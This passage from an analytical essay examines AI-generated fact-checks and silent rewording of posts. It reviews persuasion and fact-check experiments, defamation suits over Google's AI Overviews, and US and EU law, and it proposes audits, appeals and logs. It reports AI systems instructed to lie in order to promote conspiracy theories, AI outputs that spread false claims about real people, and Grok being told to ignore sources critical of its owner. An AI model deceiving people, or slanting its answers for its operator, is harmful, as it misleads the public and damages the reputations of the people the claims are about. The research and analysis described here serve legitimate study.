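| One tailored message and no conversation | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

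Removing the facts was the only change that made a large difference, so the evidence clearly accounted for most of the effect. The GPT-4 groups were too small to reveal differences of less than about six points, so the warning or the shorter answers may also have had some effect. People who distrusted AI still changed their beliefs by about 10.7 points.

The single message is closest to a Community Note, and it kept an estimated 79% of the standard conversation's effect. However, GPT-5.2 wrote each message to answer one person's stated reasons, while a note on the Mill Road post has to serve every reader. A note is also only a couple of sentences long, and even the "short" conversations ran to about 590 words.

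Most participants still leaned towards their theory after the 14.6-point drop. Among those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it after the GPT-5.2 conversation, compared with 1.5% of those who talked about something else. The other three-quarters of the GPT-5.2 group were, on average, less sure of their theory than before.

### Persuasion in the wrong direction

Conversations with AI can also spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,996 Americans who each discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. When they used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.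 The ordinary GPT-4o shifted beliefs nearly as much in both directions. Fact-checks classed 91% of the theories as false.

Truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from arguing for the theories to 4.6 points, and left the drop from arguing against them at 11.0. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the operator, whose instructions decide which side the AI argues. Under the accuracy instruction, only 5.9% of the AI's claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, yet belief still rose. This suggests that a one-sided choice of mostly accurate facts can mislead, which is a risk for annotations too.

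People couldn't reliably tell which AI deserved their trust. Participants' trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI argued for the theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against. They also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative. An operator that judged its corrections by user satisfaction, as Google does with its headlines, could come to prefer the misleading ones.

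The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 below where it had started. The effect of a wrong correction can therefore be undone, at least when the retraction comes within minutes and rebuts each false claim specifically. If a platform deletes a wrong note from the Mill Road post without explanation, readers who saw the note aren't told what it got wrong.

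### When the AI is wrong or unsure

Someone asking about a headline doesn't know whether the AI has got it right. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, and others saw or could choose to see fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. Half the participants said which headlines they believed, and half said which they would share. The researchers measured the effect on discernment:

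discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 percentage points. Among people who had to view ChatGPT's fact-checks, discernment fell by 4.5 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

ChatGPT's failure came from how it handled the true headlines. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it confirmed only 3 of the true ones, labeled 4 false and gave an uncertain verdict on 13. Belief in the true headlines that it labeled false dropped by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines with uncertain verdicts rose by 9.12. These results come from a handful of headlines and a model that had no web search and is now very old.

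Accuracy explains much of the difference from He and colleagues' later experiments, in which the chatbots were right about at least 80% of headlines. In the first of them, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust by 0.93 points on a five-point scale and an incorrect one lowered it by 0.96. If *a* is the share of true headlines on which the chatbot is right, and it always gives a verdict, then

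average change in trust in true headlines = 0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*)

This is positive whenever *a* is above about 51%. For false headlines, a correct verdict lowered trust by 0.78 points and a wrong one raised it by 0.45, so the chatbot helps on average if it is right more than about 37% of the time. A fairly poor checker can therefore improve its readers' judgement overall. That doesn't reduce the harm to someone whose true claim it got wrong, or to anyone who needed to know about the other seven beams.

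An honest system will sometimes have to say it doesn't know, and the evidence on how people respond is mixed. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, uncertain answers made false headlines more believable. In He and colleagues' two experiments, they made false headlines less believable, by 0.49 and 0.66 points, but in one of the two they also reduced trust in true headlines by 0.63 points. The wording may explain the difference. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 tended to call a story "possible", which sounds like mild support, while He and colleagues' chatbots began with "Unverifiable", which sounds like a judgment against it.

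### Does it matter who is correcting?

Renault and colleagues tested LLM fact-checks on 1,592 Americans. The checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew which model had written a check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity.

Political slant made little difference to the influence of He and colleagues' chatbots, but those chatbots had no famous name attached, whereas Grok is associated with Elon Musk. A brand may divide readers more than the content of its answers. An operator with a divisive name could therefore have an incentive to leave it off to persuade more people, even though the name is one of the few things readers can use to judge where a correction comes from.

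AI labels may work better than fact-checkers' labels on some people who distrust fact-checkers. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) reports an experiment in which Republicans used a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. The 1,209 people in the analysis reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of posts without labels, and labels lowered this by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels had the most reliable effect, and labels from independent fact-checkers had none that was reliable.

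That gain is much smaller than the reductions in survey experiments, and it may not last. Hegemann points out that in a 2020 study, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. If opinions of AI could change that much in five years, a few well-publicised false corrections might change them back.

People who correct others online often get insulted for it, and asking Grok to make the correction seems to reduce this. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 in which they called on Grok. The posts covered election denial, vaccines, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections had drawn at least one personal attack on the author, and none of the Grok corrections had.

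The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two groups weren't quite alike. Caramancion counted a question to Grok, such as whether a claim was true, as a correction, and a question is less likely to anger an opponent than a flat contradiction. The sample also included only corrections with at least one reply. Grok's own answer may have counted as that reply, so some of the Grok corrections may have had no human replies. Even so, if fewer insults lead more people to challenge false claims, that is a benefit, separate from whether Grok's answer is right.

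### What happens to all the other claims

Labelling some false claims can make the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. A headline may lack a warning because nobody has checked it or because it passed a check, and some readers assume that it passed. In one of their experiments, people were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none had a label. When many false headlines had one, people were willing to share 36.2% of those without. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, quotes the researchers' concern that warnings on blatant falsehoods could make subtler and more insidious ones seem more accurate.

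Labelling some true headlines "verified" removed the effect, because readers no longer took a missing label as a sign that a claim had passed a check. X, by contrast, displays notes that criticise a post but none that confirm one. Notes are rare, though, so readers may not infer anything from a missing one. The effect would matter more if AI annotated a large share of false posts and missed the rest.

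Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a different drawback in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. In three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, they tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three interventions lowered belief in true information as well as false information, probably because frequent talk of "misinformation" makes people more sceptical of all information.

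Most claims people see are true, so a small drop in belief in true claims can outweigh a large drop in belief in false ones. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and corrections cut the reader's belief in the false ones from 40% to 29%, as an average warning label might. The reader then believes five or six fewer false claims. But if the corrections also make the reader one percentage point less likely to believe the 950 true claims, the reader wrongly doubts nine or ten more of those.

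The one-point figure is invented, and corrections don't always have this effect. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points and hardly changed belief in false ones, because participants saw checks on the true headlines too. Hegemann's labels also helped people tell true posts from false ones. Scepticism seems most likely to spread when readers hear only about falsehoods. This is another reason to build systems that confirm true claims, which many people who question posts on X need anyway.

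### Explanations earn more trust than verdicts

Drolsbach and colleagues asked whether people trust corrections more when they come from ordinary users or when they give reasons. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the group, the misleading posts had no label, a flag from experts, a flag from the community, or a real Community Note that explained the problem. Participants rated each correction, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

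| Correction | Average trust | Increase in how misleading people rated the misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flag from experts | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Flag from the community | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Community Note with an explanation | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

People trusted the community's flag slightly less than the experts' flag, so the note's advantage came from its explanation and not from who had written it. A note gained an estimated 4.8 percentage points of trust over an expert flag, after adjusting for differences between people and posts. Both political sides trusted notes more than flags. Trump supporters gave notes an average trust score of 0.58, and Biden supporters gave them 0.68. The gain was smallest, at 2.3 points, when Trump supporters saw a note on a misleading post that suited their own side.

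The experiment used only notes that raters on X had already found helpful, all on misleading posts, so it can't show how much people would trust a false correction, or how much trust they would lose once they found out. The result is a bad sign for replacing claims, because people trust the explanation more than any other part of a correction. A platform that changed 11 beams to 4 inside the resident's sentence would leave the explanation out.

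### An experiment on silent rewording

None of these studies tested what people believe after reading a claim that a platform has reworded without telling them, or what they think of the platform when they find out. The nearest evidence is mixed. Participants whom an AI had misled about conspiracy theories trusted AI more right after the conversation, but they didn't yet know about the deception. *Just the Facts* cites research showing that people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's, which suggests that they would trust the platform less if they discovered the rewording.

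A direct test could use a simulated feed like Hegemann's. Researchers would randomly give each participant one of four versions of the same posts:

- the original words;
- the original words with a note;
- the corrected words, with a visible notice and a link to the original;
- the corrected words, with no notice.

Some of the corrections would have to be wrong, such as one that changes a correct count of 11 beams to 4, because a test with only accurate corrections would almost inevitably make replacement look good. Participants would then answer questions about the facts, what the author had said, and how much they trusted the author and the platform.

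In the second stage, half of each group would learn which posts the platform had altered and which corrections were wrong. Everyone would then see new posts with accurate notes. The most important result would be whether people who had just learned about the silent rewording still believed those notes. If they didn't, replacing some claims would also make the platform's notes less effective. Because the effects of corrections can fade quickly, a follow-up a month later would test whether the loss of trust outlasted the gain in accuracy.

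The test would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups in the share of people who believe something, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people, where *p* is the share who believe it. For a five-point difference around 50%, that is 1,600 people a group. Four versions, each with and without the disclosure, make eight groups and 12,800 people, slightly fewer than Martel and Rand had in their pooled experiments. Having each person judge several posts would reduce the number.

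Researchers would have to deceive participants temporarily, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did, and correct every false statement at the end. A platform could test far more people by running the same experiment on its own users, but they would not have agreed to take part.

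## Who is responsible for a wrong correction, and which safeguards would help?

Most lawsuits over false statements by AI systems have concerned chatbot answers and search summaries, not corrections to posts. These cases are still the best guide to who would be liable for a wrong correction, because the false text came from the company's own system. They are relevant whether the system annotates a post or replaces its text, since the operator supplies new words either way.

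### Suing over an AI's false statement

In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts. Some had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued it. The false claim appeared in an AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's complaint, which alleges that none of the numerous sources Google cited contained the claim. One customer dropped a $150,000 contract. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026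 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

Wolf River appears to be a private party with evidence of real losses, which makes its case stronger than most. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has to prove actual malice. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge let him sue over 22 statements by Google's AI, including that he took part in the 2021 Capitol riot and had a criminal record. Google doesn't argue that the statements are true. Starbuck had complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements began on 14 August. The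 judge noted that refusing to retract a falsehood can support an inference of actual malice.

The ruling shows only that Starbuck's case is possible. Google assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory, and it didn't rely on platform immunity. Starbuck still has to prove that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or didn't care whether it was, which is difficult when nobody wrote the sentence. Adams also had to take seriously the chatbot's "admission" that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, because judges at this stage give plaintiffs the benefit of the doubt. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood and dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

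James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google for defamation, alleging that an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A judge let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene also alleges Google privately apologised in 2025 and was still publishing falsehoods about him in late September 2026.

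Google's defence is that it warns users in disclaimers that AI can make mistakes, so ordinary users wouldn't take an AI Overview as stating facts (Law360, 2026). OpenAI won a Georgia case in 2025 partly on such grounds, after evidence showed that the only person who received ChatGPT's false statement had not believed it. This defence is a poor fit for a system that corrects claims, because an operator that puts "The inspection report lists cracks in 4 of 14 beams" under someone's post wants people to believe it.

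A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews confused two publishers with other companies and tied them to scams. The court reasoned that an overview is Google's own content, not a list of search results, Techdirt reported. Google hadn't corrected the text even after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International. Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling* that Google would appeal.

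### Does US immunity cover words the platform wrote?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a resident posts a false figure about Mill Road bridge, the platform isn't liable for it. But the law also counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it.

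*Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) treats Grok's verdict on a user's post as separate information from the post itself. If Grok only points to news reports, X can argue that it offers a neutral tool, but that argument is weaker when Grok writes the verdict itself. Villanueva cites a federal appeals court that refused Section 230 protection to a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors, but finds no court that has set a clear rule for a platform's own fact-checks.

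Most lawyers who have written about the question doubt that Section 230 immunity applies. The law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content in *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026). The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) describes the lawyer Graham Ryan's prediction that courts won't protect AI that materially contributes to content. A second part of the law protects platforms that restrict material in good faith, but Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this part assumes the platform is moderating somebody else's content.

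The closest case to AI rewriting concerns advertisements. Scammers used a Meta tool that generates new text and images around an advertiser's message, and investors who lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued Meta. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. The judge wrote that the wording drew on the scammers' ideas but "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day the judge dismissed a companion case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta had shown scam ads to more people. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the investors lost anyway, because if Meta had helped write the ads, theirs was a securities claim, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law. No court therefore decided whether Meta was responsible for the text.

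Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, makes a similar distinction: a platform may keep its Section 230 immunity if it uses AI to moderate posts, but may lose it if it uses AI to enhance or revise them. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid the lawsuit altogether. Techdirt objects that the law's main value lay in ending bad cases early.

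On this reading, X has more legal protection for notes that volunteers write than for notes that its own Community Writer drafts. By writing more than half of the displayed notes, X may have taken on legal responsibility that it didn't have when it only scored them.

A note can still be lawful without Section 230 immunity. The journalist John Stossel sued Meta and outside fact-checkers over labels on two climate videos and lost in *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court, 2022), where the judge did not decide whether Section 230 applied. According to *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations* (2022), also on Goldman's blog, the judge reasoned that the "missing context" label was the reviewer's interpretation and that the linked article disclosed the facts behind it. A label that links to its basis is therefore easier to defend. A plain number such as 4 would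 be harder to defend as an opinion.

### Government pressure and the platform's own voice

US officials have no equivalent of Singapore's correction orders, but they can pressure platforms. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it considered claims by two states and five social media users that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had gone too far, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more.

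A false correction would be even harder to trace to an official. If a system ranks the CDC as a top source and the CDC changes its page, the government's wording reaches readers without any official contacting the system's operator.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could filter, rank and label posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them. A state that tried to forbid fact-checking notes would therefore probably lose. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether this protection weakens when an AI rather than a person makes the editorial choice. Neither case involved a platform changing a user's words, and the right to speak doesn't exempt a company from defamation law.

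### The European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives authors rights that US law doesn't. Under Article 17, a platform that removes, hides or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must tell the author why, including which facts it relied on and whether it used automation. Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automation alone. Under Article 21, the author can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" in the design of their services. Villanueva thinks this duty suits a platform that both spreads posts and fact-checks them, though the term is vague.

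Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Makers of text-generating systems must also add a mark that software can detect, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marking rule exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the meaning. Changing "11" to "4" substantially alters a claim, even though it edits only one number, so it shouldn't be exempt.

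### Where replacement falls

| Rule | A note beside the post | New words in place of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Protects notes that users write, probably not those the platform's AI writes | Probably doesn't protect the new words |
| US defamation law | Often treats a note as opinion if it discloses its basis | Applies if the new words damage somebody's reputation |
| DSA reasons and appeals | Apply if the platform also hides or demotes the post | Unclear, because the rules don't mention rewording |
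| AI Act disclosure | Readers must learn that AI wrote it, with an exception for human review | Readers must learn that AI altered it, with the same exception, but not what it said before |

A platform that reworded the Mill Road post could argue under the DSA that the post is still up, and that it wasn't enforcing its terms because they don't forbid getting a number wrong. The resident would reply that the rewording has the same effect as removing the original words, because nobody can see them any more. The AI Act's disclosure rule would help readers more than the resident. It wouldn't apply if a moderator approved the new sentence and the platform accepted editorial responsibility, although accepting that responsibility would make it harder for the platform to blame the user for the content.

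In the United States, the resident would probably have no defamation claim, since a sentence about 4 cracked beams damages nobody's reputation. Altered words can be defamatory when they make the supposed speaker look bad. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that a journalist had allegedly invented, and the Supreme Court held that altering a quotation can show knowledge of falsity only if it materially changes the meaning. Terms of service are another obstacle, because those of X and many other platforms include a licence to adapt and modify users' posts.

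Consumer law might fit better. Villanueva points to the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive practices, which depends on whether a product's design is likely to mislead people. A platform that shows a sentence it wrote under a resident's name and photo is arguably likely to mislead readers.

### Showing the change and its sources

Operators can adopt better safeguards without waiting for the courts. An operator that rewords a post could keep the original visible and mark the change, for example by striking out "11" and putting "4" beside it. That would give a rewrite the main advantages of a note. Crowell & Moring advises platforms to label AI text separately from users' text and keep records, though mainly to protect the platforms in court. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, in which people trusted notes with explanations more than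 flags without them.

Marking the changes in a rewritten claim works best when a single number changes. The marks are harder to follow if the rewrite drops "may" or turns a joke into a literal statement. An operator can also hide the marks, as Google hid its notice about AI headlines behind "See more".

Every correction should also give the date of its source, because many wrong corrections were accurate in the past. The Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-drafted note saying that an incident in September 2025 took place "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Another called the sitting president a private citizen. Raters rejected both notes. A note reading "4 of 14 beams, inspection of March 2025" would let a resident with a newer report see that the note is out of date. But readers can't tell from the date whether a newer report exists, and the newest version isn't always the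 best, as the CDC's page on autism shows.

### Declining and confirming

Some claims are too new to check, and some posts contain no claim. Purnell found that AI accounts had classified every post they wrote notes on as misleading. One note gave the correct location of a public figure at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which Purnell estimates took about 6,900 hours.

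A system should therefore be able to answer "I can't tell" or not answer. Grok did this consistently with the rumour about the Iranian general, but not with the fake airport video. Villanueva suggests passing viral claims about conflicts to a person, and accepts that they are hard to recognise in real time. Declining leaves some false claims uncorrected while they spread fastest. It also gives operators an easy way to protect their friends and themselves, because a system that labels every accusation against its owner unverifiable never makes a false correction. Operators should publish the claims they decline as well as the ones they correct.

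Confirming true claims addresses the opposite failure, in which people dismiss genuine footage, such as that from the school in Minab. X still doesn't display notes that confirm a post. There is good evidence that confirmation helps, from Pennycook and colleagues' "verified" labels and from the human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. But a wrong confirmation gives a falsehood the system's authority, as when He and colleagues' chatbots called false headlines true.

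### Appeals and second looks

An author may know something that the system doesn't, as a resident with the second inspection report would, and an appeal lets the author supply that information. Readers of Grokipedia could get errors fixed by suggesting corrections, until Grok stopped reviewing them. The lawsuits against Google suggest that people may sue when their complaints go unanswered. Keene, Starbuck and the Munich publishers all say they told Google about the falsehoods before going to court.

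Those plaintiffs were the people in the story and hadn't written the posts Google corrected, so an appeal open only to authors would not have helped them. People who write false posts will appeal too, and someone has to read their appeals. It also matters who decides, since Singapore's ministers rejected most requests to change or cancel their own orders. Above all, people can appeal only if they know about the correction, so an operator that rewords a post has to notify its author.

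Appeals don't catch mistakes that nobody notices, such as a note that became wrong when its source changed. An operator could store the source, passage and date behind each correction and have a program check the sources regularly. If a source had changed, a person would review the correction. Facebook's outdated rule on the origin of COVID-19 shows why these checks are needed. X currently makes a note's status permanent after two weeks, so a note on the Mill Road post could stay up after a second inspection had disproved it.

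Even with review, a person still has to judge whether the source changed for a good reason, and quietly deleting a wrong version doesn't inform the people who saw it. The operator should tell them specifically what was wrong, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did with the participants they had misled.

### Public logs and a random audit

A public log would list each original claim, the correction, its source, the date, the model and any later change. Without one, outsiders can't count an operator's mistakes, which makes all the other failures hard to measure. The evidence for logs comes from research on Community Notes, including Purnell's, most of which exists because X publishes its notes and ratings. Meta publishes less, and researchers know less about its notes. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to send their statements of reasons for moderation decisions to a public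 database, which shows that logging at this scale is feasible.

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. They also preserve claims that people have since deleted out of embarrassment, and they help manipulators see which tactics work.

Nobody needs to read every entry. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

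corrections. If the auditor expects 2% of corrections to be wrong and wants to be within half a percentage point, then

*n* = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

If 2% of a system's corrections are wrong, an auditor who checks a random sample of 3,000 should find about 60 errors and could report a rate between 1.5% and 2.5%. A sample of about that size would be enough whether the system had made a hundred thousand corrections or ten million. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many. A small sample can mislead badly, because 100 corrections from the same system would contain no errors about 13% of the time.

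Purnell assumes that each check takes between 20 minutes and two hours, at a professional editing rate of $55.11 an hour. The audit would then cost between $55,000 and $332,000, or about $166,000 if each check took an hour. An operator working in ten languages would need a sample of the same size in each language to be equally sure about all of them.

The calculation assumes that the auditors are always right. If they misjudged 2% of the right corrections and 2% of the wrong ones, they would report that about 3.9% were wrong, nearly double the true rate. Professional fact-checkers disagree far more often than that, so an audit would need at least two people per correction and a published account of their disagreements. The sample also covers only corrected claims, so auditors would have to check uncorrected posts as well to find out how many false claims the system missed.

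### Who approves and who drafts

Someone other than the drafter should approve a correction before it appears, because drafting systems miss their own mistakes. X's raters kept the false note about the Boston protest off the post, along with the notes that left out a president. Raters are less likely to catch errors they share, and approval stalls when the two camps of raters disagree. A second AI would be faster than human raters but would probably make many of the same mistakes as the drafter.

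Having someone other than the platform's operator draft corrections addresses a conflict of interest. For example, X's Community Writer can write notes on posts about X, and xAI once told Grok to ignore sources critical of its owner. Meta's fact-checking programme is the best example of separation. According to Meta's website, as quoted in the court order in *Stossel v. Meta Platforms*, Meta sets the rating guidelines, outside fact-checkers rate the posts, and "Facebook does not make changes to ratings".

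Under that arrangement, fact-checkers made their own judgments but Meta paid them, and Meta ended the US programme when it chose to. Outside drafters may also all use the same company's model. Fact-checkers would be more independent if platforms had to pay into a fund but couldn't choose who received the money. However, someone would have to run the fund, and a government might want that role, which could give it influence over the fact-checkers.

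### Delay and expense

Approval takes time, and a post may get half its reposts while raters are still deciding on a note. Publishing corrections immediately and hearing appeals afterwards would reach more people but would also spread more wrong corrections. Since a wrong note does less harm than a wrong rewrite, an operator could reasonably publish some notes quickly and never reword a post without prior approval.

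Professional approval is also expensive. X's Community Writer submitted about 40,000 notes in four weeks of June 2026. If a professional spent an hour on each at Purnell's rate, X would pay about $2.2 million every four weeks, many times the price of an audit. Random audits are therefore a cheaper way to find out how bad a system is, though they don't help the people it has already corrected wrongly.

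Large companies can afford these costs more easily than the hobbyists who run independent note writers, so strict rules could leave fewer correctors. Purnell urges US policymakers to keep Section 230 as it is and avoid European-style rules, arguing that legal freedom made Community Notes possible. The argument has some force, but X chose to publish the data behind Purnell's study and could stop doing so.

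### Letting users choose

Some people would rather have several competing correctors than better rules for a single one. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed that independent services, which they called middleware, should sit between platforms and users and label or filter posts. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to labelling services that other people run. A reader who distrusts the council's figures could pick a service that relies on independent engineers, and no operator's version would be official for everybody.

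Letting people choose their corrector would weaken any one operator's power and give people a way out when a system ignores complaints. It wouldn't reliably reward accuracy, because many people would pick a corrector that shares their politics, as most participants did in the study by He and colleagues. Most people also keep the default settings, so the platform's own corrector would probably remain the most influential. Choice does little for the person a claim is about, since Keene can't control where his neighbours look him up, even if he stops using Google himself.

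Giving readers a choice of services also depends on keeping the original words. If a platform has already changed 11 beams to 4 in the resident's post, every service a reader might subscribe to will check a claim the resident never made.
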